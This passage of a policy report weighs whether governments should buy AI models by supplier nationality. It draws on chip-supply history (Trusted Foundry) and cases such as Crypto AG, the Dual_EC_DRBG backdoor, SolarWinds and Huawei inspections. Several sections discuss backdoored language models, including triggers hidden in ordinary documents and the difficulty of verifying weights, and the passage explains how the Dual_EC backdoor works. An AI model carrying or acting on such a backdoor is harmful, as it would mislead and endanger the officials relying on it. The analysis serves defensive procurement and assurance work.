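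Grogan (2026) goes further in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, arguing that a government that holds the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", because no supplier can withdraw the model or impose its own policy on how officials use it. On this account, publishing a model's weights gives the governments that run it more control.

The Czech Republic has written part of this view into its rules. In July 2025 NÚKIB (2025) rated the use of DeepSeek's services on important state systems as a high threat, partly because the company is subject to Chinese law. But it exempted DeepSeek's open-source models if they run locally and cannot communicate with the company's servers. The Pentagon would need a waiver to run the same models this way.

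Local control protects better against leaks and cut-offs than against backdoors. A backdoor's trigger could arrive in an ordinary document, and the harmful output might be a few lines of insecure code that an official then copies into another system. Isolating the model would not prevent this, so someone would have to check the code. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that an open model's origins can be uncertain, that users may be able to remove its safeguards, and that its developer may not publish the weights of future versions. A government that holds the weights also needs the hardware to run them. The Chinese developer Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, more than many ministries own.

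If governments followed this advice, the safety practices that spread would be those of organisations that run models, such as containment, monitoring and testing before use. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise urges countries such as the UK and Canada to compete on using AI well, and calls safety "the tracks on which it progresses". Developers would face much less pressure, because a company like Moonshot need not answer to a ministry that has downloaded its weights for free. The objection from Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey applies here too, since the ministry has access to the model but no influence over its training.

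### Whether sovereignty feeds a race

Some critics think pursuing domestic AI makes everyone less safe. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which a country sources the data, computing power, talent and energy for its AI at home, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of these. Frazier warns that widespread pursuit of strong sovereignty raises the odds of an "all-out AI arms race".

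On this view, a government that sees AI as a security asset channels development through institutions with security clearance, and the huge cost of development favours organisations with state backing and military ties. Money and talent move towards weapons and intelligence. Research that used to cross borders stays inside national laboratories under strict security rules. Other countries see this and do the same, creating the hostile competition they all feared. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, also concludes that pursuing national leadership might lead to an arms race. Singh and Sengupta add that sovereign AI policies can undermine the interoperability that makes AI systems useful.

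Secrecy is probably the most direct threat to safety practices, because a laboratory can't adopt a test it isn't allowed to read about. A race would also give developers less time for testing.

The usual reply is that a state learns how models work by training its own, so its engineers can judge what foreign developers say about theirs. Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to build this expertise even if the partnership never reaches the frontier. A government that owns a model may also have more reason to care about safety, since it makes the training decisions and will be blamed for failures.

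The reply is plausible on expertise but weaker on motive, because the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford found that shared dangers have so far had little place in debates about sovereignty. A government might also take great care over its own model without sharing its methods.

Frazier's charge best fits two kinds of preference, domestic-only rules and state-funded frontier models. It hardly fits a ban on one Chinese developer, and buying from allies is close to what Frazier calls weak sovereignty. A multinational partnership is harder to place, because it would pool research among its members but add another competitor at the frontier. Frazier's remedies include agreements under which countries share AI technology by default and have to justify withholding it. Under these agreements, countries that accepted more transparency would get more advanced technology.

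### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

- What did earlier programmes achieve? The Pentagon spent years buying sensitive chips from vetted domestic suppliers, and governments have excluded foreign suppliers of other technologies. If these efforts kept tampering out at a bearable cost, the case for buying domestic is much stronger.
- Where does sabotage enter? The case for origin rules is strongest if the main danger is a hostile government giving orders to its own developers.
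- Can a buyer detect it? The second view depends heavily on this. Semgrep's admission that detection is unreliable supports NÚKIB's case for trusting the manufacturer as well as Semgrep's own case for better records.
- Who tests domestic suppliers? A state's power to inspect its own companies is worth little if it is reluctant to use it on a national champion.
- How do safety practices travel? They might spread through contract terms, through researchers changing jobs, or through joint testing such as the British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3. A national preference could block some of these routes and leave others open.
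- What does revocable access do? The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other governments a reason to build their own. It might also make them willing to accept safety commitments in exchange for a guaranteed supply, if they believed the guarantee.

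## What the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry programme secured and what it did not

The closest precedent for origin rules on AI models comes from computer chips. Since 2004, under its Trusted Foundry programme, the US Department of Defense has bought many of its most sensitive custom chips from suppliers in the United States whose staff and premises it has vetted. The programme aimed to prevent leaks of secret designs and the insertion of malicious circuits. The public evidence that it protected designs is much stronger than the evidence that it prevented tampering.

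### From IBM to GlobalFoundries

In the 1960s and 1970s the Pentagon bought enough chips to steer the industry. According to Cohen, Leheny and colleagues, it paid premium prices for early access to the technology, which went into systems such as the Minuteman II missile. Commercial demand then grew far beyond the military's, and most manufacturing moved abroad, mainly to Asia. Officials worried that an adversary could tamper with a chip while a foreign factory was making it.

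In 2003 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up the Trusted Foundry programme the next year. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to its customers' designs. A new NSA office managed a contract with IBM, the only US-based company able to make the advanced chips that the military and the intelligence agencies needed. Government Accountability Office (GAO) testimony to Congress describes the contract as annual (Mak, 2015, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*), but Blessing describes it as lasting ten years. The government probably renewed a longer agreement every year.

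In 2006 the Pentagon began to accredit other companies through its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA). Accreditation let them bid for work as trusted suppliers but did not guarantee orders. A 2012 Pentagon instruction required military programmes to buy chips custom-made for military use from accredited suppliers. By August 2014 there were 63 accredited companies besides IBM, 15 of which could manufacture chips. But industry officials told GAO that contractors had made little use of these companies, mainly because they lacked IBM's technology.

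Then IBM decided to leave chip manufacturing and paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over the business, according to *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023). Coleman, the US Air Force's chief scientist, chaired a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities that reviewed the Pentagon's approach at Congress's request. GlobalFoundries was based in the United States, but its main investor was Mubadala, which manages money for the government of the United Arab Emirates.

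The federal committee that screens foreign investment approved the sale, which closed in July 2015. As part of the security arrangements, the Pentagon moved IBM's contract to GlobalFoundries' American arm, with an option to renew it each year until 2023. Officials also worked to get the new owner accredited. They had little choice, because losing the IBM plants would have cost the department alone more than $1 billion, according to an estimate the Pentagon's Andre Gudger gave at a hearing that October, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security* (2015).

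GlobalFoundries remained a trusted supplier, but in 2018 it stopped pursuing the most advanced generations of chips, those labelled below 12 nanometres (nm). It still won a new ten-year contract in September 2023, with $17.3 million to start and a ceiling of $3.1 billion, as GlobalFoundries (2023) announced. The contract covers chips of 12 nm and larger made at its American plants.

### What accreditation controls

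Under the programme, the Pentagon decides whether to trust a chip by assessing the people and processes that design, make and distribute it. DMEA accredits companies for separate services, including design, mask making, manufacturing, packaging, testing and brokerage. By September 2023 it had accredited 193 services at 83 suppliers, according to Chesebrough (2023).

Coleman's panel gives examples of the controls that a classified chip, such as one for a missile, may need. The supplier must first get a security clearance for its premises and for the staff who will do the work. Engineers design the circuit on a classified network. The factory turns the design into masks, the stencils it uses to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and cleared staff oversee the handling of both masks and wafers. Workers cut up the wafers and package the chips in a protected room. For sensitive but unclassified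 designs, the panel's examples include keeping customers' data separate from each other and having a procedure for scrapped wafers, which still contain the circuit.

These controls protect mainly against theft. They should also deter tampering somewhat, because outsiders cannot easily reach the chip and cleared employees have passed a background check. But Coleman's panel found that the programme "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice keeps chips intact. The panel concluded that one can reasonably assume, but not prove, that cleared staff have not subverted the manufacturing process.

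The panel also rated the risks at each stage of making a custom chip:

| Stage | Risk of tampering | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the military programme's choices |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the military programme's choices |
| Making the masks | Medium to low | Low |
| Making the wafers | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
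| Testing the finished chip | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and loading of software | High | Depends on the military programme's choices |

Past security efforts had concentrated on masks and wafers, where the panel saw the least risk. An adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip unnoticed in a modern automated factory, which measures everything closely. Design and testing involve more people making more decisions, and a change there is easier to pass off as legitimate work.

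Some of the panel's members worked for companies such as Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft, which might gain if the Pentagon worried less about factories. But the panel also included specialists from the NSA and the Pentagon, and it reached its findings by consensus.

### The chips it left out

As of 2021, trusted foundries made 2% of the chips for military systems, according to Aviation Week's *How Aerospace Can Improve Its Supply Of Semiconductors*. Most of the rest were ordinary commercial parts. The 2012 instruction on accredited suppliers applied to custom chips, so a contractor could buy a standard processor or memory chip from a company with factories anywhere. Some custom chips also came from outside the accredited system.

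The 2% figure understates the programme's importance, because it counts a chip for a nuclear weapon the same as one for an office printer. Some of the trusted foundries' chips were hardened against radiation. But a saboteur could attack a less secret component instead. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer who led work on trusted chips, told the 2015 hearing that every part in a system is critical to some degree, or it wouldn't be there. The Navy was buying "racks and racks" of commercial circuit boards, and the military used far too many chips to test them all.

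### Dependence, cost and delay

The Defense Science Board, a group of outside Pentagon advisers, warned in February 2005 that the department had "no overall vision" of its future chip needs and dealt with supply problems only as they arose. It urged prompt action. Ten years later, Mak told Congress that the Pentagon's strategy had addressed malicious content and leaks but not the risk of relying on one company. When IBM sold its plants, GAO found no near-term alternative.

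The Pentagon could not fix this by spending a little more. Gudger told the hearing that updating a factory cost $5 billion to $10 billion, while the department accounted for less than 1% of the chip market. Its orders were small and unusual, and it needed some parts for decades after commercial customers had stopped buying them, so factory owners had little reason to rearrange their business around it. Another Pentagon official, Kristen Baldwin, said that the number of leading-edge foundries in the United States had fallen from about ten to about four in a decade.

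The programme also fell behind technically. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found the programme's sites "far behind the leading edge". In its example, if the Pentagon had wanted to build its own AI supercomputer, it would have had to start around 2018, when commercial companies did, and its own security rules would have required it to make its own chips at 90 nm. That figure may be too pessimistic, since Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the trusted plant could make chips down to 32 nm. Even at 32 nm, the plant was generations behind, because Hamilton had described 10 nm as the state of the art in 2015. DMEA did not accredit GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process until March 2023.

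A new military satellite-navigation receiver needed a chip made with technology that no accredited supplier offered. Officials asked the Pentagon to relax the rule, and it refused. The officials then drew up their own analysis of how to guard against tampering at a commercial foundry, took it to several government laboratories and agencies, and won approval. According to Coleman, getting access to the technology took more than two years.

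The cost of the programme's security is uncertain. Estimates for adding the controls that classified work requires to a commercial production line ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and Coleman's panel did not consider them credible without further analysis. Funding for the Pentagon's wider effort on trusted and assured chips, which also pays for access to advanced technology, grew from $593 million in the 2021 fiscal year to more than $1 billion in 2024, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

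### What the programme did well

None of the reviewers wanted to close the Trusted Foundry immediately. Coleman's panel called it mature and advised the Pentagon to keep using it to protect classified designs. Some military chips reveal how a weapon or a code works, so a government has good reason to restrict who sees them even if it doesn't fear sabotage. But the panel warned that a system based on trusting people can also fail to keep secrets.

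The programme also helped with supply. The office that ran the main contract combined orders from many small military projects, gave them access to ready-made circuit designs, and guaranteed them access to a plant that might otherwise have given priority to bigger customers. The arrangement survived the sale to GlobalFoundries, and the 2023 contract extended it for another decade. GAO fairly criticised the reliance on one supplier, but in 2004 no other American company could do the work. The Pentagon's more avoidable mistake was not developing alternatives during the ten years when IBM's plants were available.

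### From trusted people to trusted data

The Pentagon's proposed replacement, quantifiable assurance, uses records that chip factories already keep. Modern plants measure nearly every step to keep defects down. Under this approach the supplier gives the government those measurements, and analysts search them for signs of interference:

- If a batch of wafers sat idle for an unexplained period, someone may have had time to tamper with it.
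- If the factory processed the military's batch differently from others, analysts ask why.
- If the factory made more chips than the customer ordered, someone may be copying the design.
- During design, engineers can lay out the circuit in ways that prevent or reveal an unwanted addition.

These checks don't require the factory to be American or to employ cleared staff. Coleman's panel thought common standards for them could give the Pentagon access to trustworthy chips from allies in Europe, Japan and Taiwan as well as from domestic suppliers. Export controls and secrecy rules would still limit which designs could go abroad.

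Quantifiable assurance has weaknesses of its own. It works best in automated plants and is of little use in older ones that keep few digital records. Suppliers must be willing to share data they regard as trade secrets. A dishonest supplier could presumably falsify its records, so the buyer still has to trust somebody. The panel recommended independent assessors working alongside suppliers, as assessors already did in the Trusted Foundry. It also objected to the name, because evidence can support assurance but not quantify it.

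The Pentagon missed Congress's deadline of 1 January 2021 for new security standards, having begun the transition from the Trusted Foundry model only in July 2020. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) attributes the delay to the pandemic, staff turnover, and trouble developing and staffing the new procedures. The Pentagon had also wanted the NSA to co-lead the work and analyse threats, but the NSA declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time.

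The Pentagon told its inspector general that it could not plan the transition to quantifiable assurance until someone had proved that this approach protected chips at least as well as the Trusted Foundry. A congressional committee worried that this requirement was an "insurmountable hurdle" because any security model is hard to prove. The requirement was also one-sided, since nobody had proved that the Trusted Foundry prevented tampering.

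A pilot project led by Microsoft tried the new approach on three chips. BAE and Raytheon designed them, Intel manufactured two, and GlobalFoundries manufactured the third. All four companies delivered the data the government requested, most of which they already collected, and analysts found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities. But the companies supplied data in different formats, licensing terms restricted who could see some of it, and the pilot tested only the lowest of three planned levels of assurance. In August 2023 Coleman's panel judged that the approach was still a prototype, and in 2024 the National Academies said the Pentagon was three years behind Congress's requirements.

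The Pentagon has since added the new approach to the old one. *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, a Department of Defense instruction issued in June 2025, uses the term "evidence-based assurance" and drops the word "quantifiable". It directs officials to consider test results, a chip's security features and protection against counterfeits. They must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available, and they can count accreditation as one piece of evidence among several. In 2024 the Pentagon also awarded another domestic supplier, Intel, $3 billion to make the most advanced chips in a secure part of the company's operations.

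The NSA did not publish detailed guidance on custom chips until 25 August 2026, when it released a catalogue of threats in 18 categories and a set of recommended practices. The practices cover only the lowest of three levels of assurance, for systems whose failure could reduce the government's capabilities, according to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*. Practices for the other two levels are still to come. The NSA had already published practices at all three levels for chips that customers program after manufacture, according to its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* page. Rambus, a company that sells chip security technology, reports that the new guidance still requires accredited suppliers unless a programme requests a waiver, and that it recommends extra checks on any work done outside the accredited system.

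### Whether it prevented sabotage

Several kinds of evidence could show that the programme kept malicious circuits out. Investigators might have caught someone trying to alter a chip at an accredited supplier. A laboratory could compare random samples of chips from accredited and ordinary suppliers with their designs and count the unexplained changes in each group. Or the government could have a team secretly introduce harmless alterations at accredited plants and record how many the staff noticed. The last test would be the most informative, because it would measure the controls even if no real saboteur had tried to evade them.

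No such results appear to be public. The government may know more than it has released, since GAO's full 2015 report is restricted and Coleman's panel received classified briefings. Most of the public examples are of something else. At the 2015 hearing, Hamilton passed around a part from a counterfeiting investigation and described a growing problem with unauthorised clones. Counterfeiters usually want money, so these cases are weak evidence about sabotage. Representative Jackie Speier described a hypothetical Chinese kill switch that blacks out a warship's radar.

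The lack of known sabotage at trusted foundries does not show that the programme prevented it, because there does not seem to be a confirmed public case of deliberate sabotage in the commercial chips that make up most of the military's supply either. Perhaps adversaries rarely attempt it, or perhaps nobody has detected it.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

With a chip's design files, a laboratory can check the finished chip for circuits that should not be there. Hamilton told Congress that having these files greatly reduces the time and cost of checking, and the military's laboratories use the slogan "acquire to verify" to encourage officials to ask for them in contracts. The search is still hard because a kill switch might need only about 1,000 transistors, and the largest commercial chip in 2015 had 20 billion.

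A language model has no such blueprint, because nobody can say in advance what each of its weights should be. A buyer with every file could try to repeat the training, but this would cost about as much as the original run and would probably produce somewhat different weights even without any tampering. A government buying a model therefore lacks one of the best checks available when buying a chip.

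This difference matters less than it appears, because a chip made from a tampered design will still match its blueprint. Training a model is more like designing a chip than manufacturing one, since it determines what the product will do. Copying the finished weights onto a server is the closest equivalent to manufacturing, and a buyer can easily check a copy with a digital fingerprint. A government that vetted only the data centre running a model would repeat the Trusted Foundry programme's mistake of concentrating on the stages with the least risk of tampering.

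Most chips keep the same circuits for life, but a supplier may update a hosted AI model repeatedly during a single contract, so test results for one version may not hold for the next. Accreditation can cover every version the company produces, because it applies to the company's staff and procedures. But each update also gives a disloyal employee another opportunity to tamper with the model.

Staff vetting carries over to AI fairly directly, and the White House's June 2026 memo already offers AI companies help with it. But it could also cause them to lose talent. The National Academies found that export rules restricting work by foreign nationals limited the Pentagon's access to skilled chip engineers, and AI laboratories also recruit internationally. Custody records carry over too, since a developer can log who changed the training data, who started each training run and who had access to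 the weights, much as a chip factory tracks its wafers. The Pentagon's pilot suggests that companies already keep many of the records a buyer would want, and that getting them to share trade secrets is harder.

The sale of IBM's plants shows the risk of relying on ownership. The Pentagon had chosen an American company, but ten years later the plants belonged to a company whose main backer was a foreign government's investment fund. Officials kept the contract going because the location, the cleared workforce and American law still gave them considerable control, and because they had no other supplier. An AI developer could change hands in the same way, so a purchasing rule based on its nationality at the time of signing would need to cover later changes of ownership.

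Dependence on one supplier is a smaller problem for the United States in AI than it was in chips, because several of the leading developers are American. The National Academies criticised the Trusted Foundry but advised the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI models of US origin quickly. A country with only one domestic developer is more like the Pentagon in 2004. If that developer falls behind, officials who need a better model will have to use an older one or spend years arguing for an exception, as the navigation team did.

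## What other secure-supply cases show about trusting a supplier's nationality

The Trusted Foundry is a poor test of whether origin rules prevent sabotage, because there is no confirmed public case of a sabotaged military chip. Cipher machines, encryption standards and network software offer better-documented cases. Britain and the United States also have years of experience with telephone equipment from Chinese companies they distrusted, which Britain began by inspecting and the United States banned.

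### A neutral supplier: Crypto AG

A government that can't build its own secure technology may prefer a supplier from a neutral country. For decades, Crypto AG, a company based near Zug in Switzerland, sold machines for encrypting messages to governments in more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican.

From 1970, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned Crypto. *'The intelligence coup of the century'* (Miller, 2020) drew on a classified CIA history of the operation. The agencies weakened the machines' encryption so that they could read customers' messages, and they influenced whom the company hired and where it sold. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. When the BND left in the early 1990s, the CIA bought its share and continued the operation until 2018.

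Ordinary checks on the company's origin would not have revealed this. Crypto was in Switzerland and subject to Swiss law. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman who did not know that the machines he sold were rigged. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but never established who owned it, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services.

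Swiss foreign intelligence had known since 1993 that Crypto's encryption devices were weakened, and did not tell its minister. It used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages, later with American consent, so the authorities best placed to warn Crypto's customers had a reason to keep quiet.

The Soviet Union and China suspected that Crypto had ties to the West, so they never bought from it. Their caution protected them, but it was based on the company's connections rather than the country it was based in. Other customers also had reason to be suspicious, since documents released in the 1970s showed extensive correspondence between the company's founder and an NSA pioneer.

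Switzerland also used Crypto's machines, and every check found that the ones it had bought were secure. The GPDel attributes this partly to the authorities' ability to inspect the machines and influence their design. But another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation and commentary on the blog Electrospaces, states that the Swiss broadcaster SRF identified the company as Omnisec and reported that the bank UBS had also bought weakened devices.

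The committee still concluded that Switzerland could get secure encryption only from a domestic industry. In its view, the state has enough influence over a device's security only if the supplier develops and makes it in Switzerland and is demonstrably Swiss-owned. It also said the government needs its own cryptology experts to check what it buys. This is a serious argument for buying from domestic suppliers, but it depends on those checks. Officials who bought from Omnisec, a Swiss supplier, had insecure machines until the defence ministry learned of the problem and fixed it.

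Crypto AG also sold secure cipher machines to some customers and weak ones to others. So one government's clean test result is of little use to another unless both can show they have the same version of the product.

### A domestic authority: Dual_EC_DRBG

Domestic products that follow domestic standards can still have a backdoor if the standard itself contains one. In 2006 NIST, which writes the encryption standards that US agencies must follow, approved four methods for generating random-looking numbers. Encryption software uses such numbers to create secret keys, so anyone who can predict them can usually read the messages. The NSA had contributed one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

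Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain how its backdoor would work. The method uses two public points, P and Q, on a mathematical object called an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a whole number, but practically impossible to work out afterwards what that number was. The generator also holds a secret number, s, which it changes at every step:

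1. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the result's first coordinate as random output.
2. It multiplies P by s and keeps the first coordinate of the result as the next value of s.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can take one output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the first coordinate of sP is the next secret number. They can then predict everything the generator produces. Nobody else can do this by any publicly known method.

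The NSA supplied P and Q, the two constants in the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator. Researchers pointed out the possible backdoor in 2005, while the standard was still a draft, and in 2006 others showed that the output was not random enough. NIST could have fixed the second problem by discarding more of each output, which would also have made the backdoor impractical. The NSA said no fix was needed, and NIST, which had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time, accepted this.

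Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, later reviewed the decision for NIST and found it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a backdoor. His assessment was published in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. Richard George, a former NSA cryptographer, denied there was a backdoor. He told Physics World, in *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*, that the points were random, but he was relying partly on what colleagues had said about how the agency generated them.

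NIST advised against using Dual EC DRBG in September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed it from a draft revision the following April (NIST, 2014). The final version came out in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that about 70 government vendors were still using the method in September 2013. That figure probably overstates the exposure, because many products that included the method used a different one by default.

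Even a backdoor that only the NSA can use is a risk to an American agency, because somebody else may take it over. The American company Juniper Networks had used Dual_EC in its network equipment since 2008, with a Q it had chosen itself. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code. An intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with a different one, so that whoever knew the matching d could decrypt customers' private network traffic. Juniper did not disclose who was responsible. The intruder had to change only a few constants because the product already contained a generator that could hold a backdoor.

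NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether the method contained a backdoor, when they should have asked whether it could contain one. The second question was much easier to answer. NIST could easily have fixed the problem by choosing new points at random in public, so that nobody had to trust the NSA's account of the old ones.

### A domestic supplier breached from abroad: SolarWinds

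Even an honest domestic supplier can deliver a foreign state's backdoor. Many US agencies used Orion, network-monitoring software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). The intruders first inserted harmless test code to see whether anyone would notice. Starting in February 2020, they added a backdoor, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to customers in ordinary updates.

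Nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers received a tampered update, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021). The Russian hackers exploited only a small group of high-value customers. The breach exposed files and email belonging to at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to Fox's *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (2021).

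The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor, not SolarWinds or the agencies. In November 2020 FireEye noticed that somebody had broken into its own systems and traced the intrusion to Orion. The nine agencies then had to clean their networks and get an independent review to confirm the intruders had gone. Most had finished by 12 March 2021, and the rest were due to finish by the end of that month, officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021). There seems to be no reliable public total for the cost.

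SolarWinds, a US company, would have passed almost any test of nationality, but federal agencies' own precautions were weak. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that none of the 23 agencies reviewed in 2020 had fully adopted recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk. Some agencies had also kept too few records for investigators to establish what the intruders had done.

Domestic origin may have helped with the response. American officials could work directly with SolarWinds, FireEye and Microsoft, and GAO found that coordination with private companies made agencies' response more efficient. A foreign supplier might have cooperated just as readily, but the government would have had less power over one that refused.

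Attackers inserted the malicious code while SolarWinds was turning its source code, the instructions that programmers write, into a finished product, so reading the source code would not have revealed it. An independent team could have detected it by rebuilding the product from that source code and comparing the two versions, but only if repeated builds normally gave the same result. British inspectors had struggled for years with builds that did not.

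### Inspecting a foreign supplier: Huawei in Britain

British telephone companies bought a great deal of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2010 the government reached an agreement with Huawei to have specialists examine its products for security risks, instead of excluding the company. The specialists worked in Oxfordshire at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which a Huawei subsidiary owned (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report*, 2021). The government-led board reported each year on the centre's work.

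The centre had the kind of access that supporters of evidence-based assurance want, including access to Huawei's source code. Its oversight board was satisfied in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018), the board could offer "only limited assurance".

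The main reason was that the inspectors could not show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a compiler makes from source code. The obvious check is to compile the inspected source code and compare the result with the installed binary. This works only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. Otherwise the files can differ slightly, for example because the compiler records the time or because two computers have slightly different versions of a tool, and an inspector cannot easily tell whether a difference comes from a timestamp or a backdoor.

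Commsrisk reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted repeatable builds for every Huawei product in the country's networks, with inspectors checking each version against its source code. Huawei had not made this possible. It also had poor control over the software it took from other suppliers, including some software that would soon lose long-term support, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

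In 2019 the board reported further serious defects in Huawei's equipment, but the authorities did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state, Li and Soo report in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state*. The next report described a flaw of "national significance" and expressed no confidence that Huawei could complete its promised improvements, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*. In 2021 the board found considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" over three years, Total Telecom reported in *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

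By then Britain had decided to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. The decision followed American sanctions in May 2020 that cut Huawei off from chips made with US technology. The NCSC expected Huawei to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts and doubted it could vouch for the redesigned equipment. In July 2020 the government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that these and earlier restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

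The inspections were still useful. The centre found serious defects that an attacker could have exploited, regardless of who had caused them, and it openly reported what it could not check. But years of access to the source code did not produce strong assurance, because access did not give the inspectors repeatable builds or make Huawei fix its engineering. The inspections also can't show whether Huawei's code was worse than that of its European rivals, because Britain had no equivalent centre for them.

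AI buyers face a similar gap. Training is not normally repeatable in this sense, so even complete training records do not prove that the delivered weights came from the recorded training.

### Banning a foreign supplier: section 889

The United States chose to exclude certain suppliers' equipment without requiring anyone to find a backdoor in it. Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 named two Chinese equipment makers, Huawei and ZTE, and three Chinese makers of radios and cameras. From August 2019 federal agencies could not buy the covered equipment. From August 2020 they could not sign contracts with companies that used it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even for work unrelated to the government.

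Section 889 did not remove equipment that small telephone companies, many of them rural, had already installed. In March 2020, Congress created a separate programme to pay such companies to replace their Huawei and ZTE equipment, and that December it provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, estimated the eligible costs at $4.98 billion and could at first promise companies only about 40% of what they needed. Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024. In the meantime, some companies had to delay the work and leave the distrusted equipment in service.

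These sums cover only the smaller companies' replacements. They leave out what contractors spent searching their own offices and networks for banned equipment.

The policy also shows that banning a rival's suppliers differs from buying domestic. The United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment comparable to Huawei, so companies replacing it turned mainly to foreign suppliers such as Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia. The ban made it harder for the Chinese government to interfere through a supplier it could give orders to. It did not establish that the replacements were free of tampering, and it could not stop China from attacking networks by other means. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cyber security agency, CISA, disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecommunications companies.

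### What nationality predicted

| Case | Supplier's nationality | Who was behind it, or suspected | What could have caught it | Cost of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Swiss, with secret American and West German owners | CIA and BND | Analysis of the encryption by the buyer's own experts | No public total |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | American standard | Probably the NSA; at Juniper, an unidentified intruder | Independent review, and public random choice of P and Q | No public total |
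| SolarWinds | American | Russian foreign intelligence | Comparing updates with an independent build; monitoring networks | Clean-up and review at nine agencies; no reliable total |
| Huawei in Britain | Chinese | Chinese state suspected | Repeatable builds, had there been anything to find | Up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years |
| Huawei and ZTE in the US | Chinese | Chinese state suspected | Close inspection, had there been anything to find | $4.98 billion for smaller companies; almost five years to fund fully |

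These cases can't show how often suppliers from different countries are compromised, because successful sabotage stays hidden. The compromises here came to light largely through leaks, a victim's investigation and Juniper's review of its own code. Crypto's customers learned the full story only 50 years after the CIA and BND bought the company. There are probably other cases. In 2007 Swiss officials told the GPDel that many makers of encryption devices built in weaknesses for some customers at the request of American and allied intelligence agencies.

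The sample may also exaggerate the share of Western operations. American intelligence files have leaked on a large scale, and Western journalists can publish what they find in them. A Chinese or Russian equivalent of Crypto AG might be much less likely to become public. So the two cases involving American agencies don't show that Chinese suppliers are safer.

In the three cases with a known or probable compromise, the supplier's apparent nationality did not indicate the danger. Crypto was Swiss, the Dual_EC standard came from the American government, and SolarWinds was a Texas company. The Huawei cases don't show whether nationality would have predicted sabotage, because neither government published proof of a planted backdoor and inspection could not rule one out.

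Nationality was a poor guide to who might have secretly bought a supplier or broken into its systems. It was a better guide to which government could openly pressure the supplier. That power is a reasonable ground for treating a rival state's companies with more suspicion, even without proof that the state has used it.

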